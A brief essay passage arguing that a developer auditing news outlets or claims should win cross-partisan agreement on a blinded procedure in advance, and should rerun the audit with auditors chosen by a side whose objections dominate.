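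It seems better to seek agreement on the procedure than on each verdict. Before anyone knows which outlets would benefit, people from both sides could help choose the claims to audit, set the criteria and check the results with names hidden. They would then have to accept findings they dislike. Some people will reject even a fair procedure once it goes against them, and a developer should be willing to lose their approval on that question. But if the objections come mostly from one side, the developer should rerun the audit with auditors that side helped choose, because the complaints alone can't show whether the procedure was flawed or that side just disliked the results.
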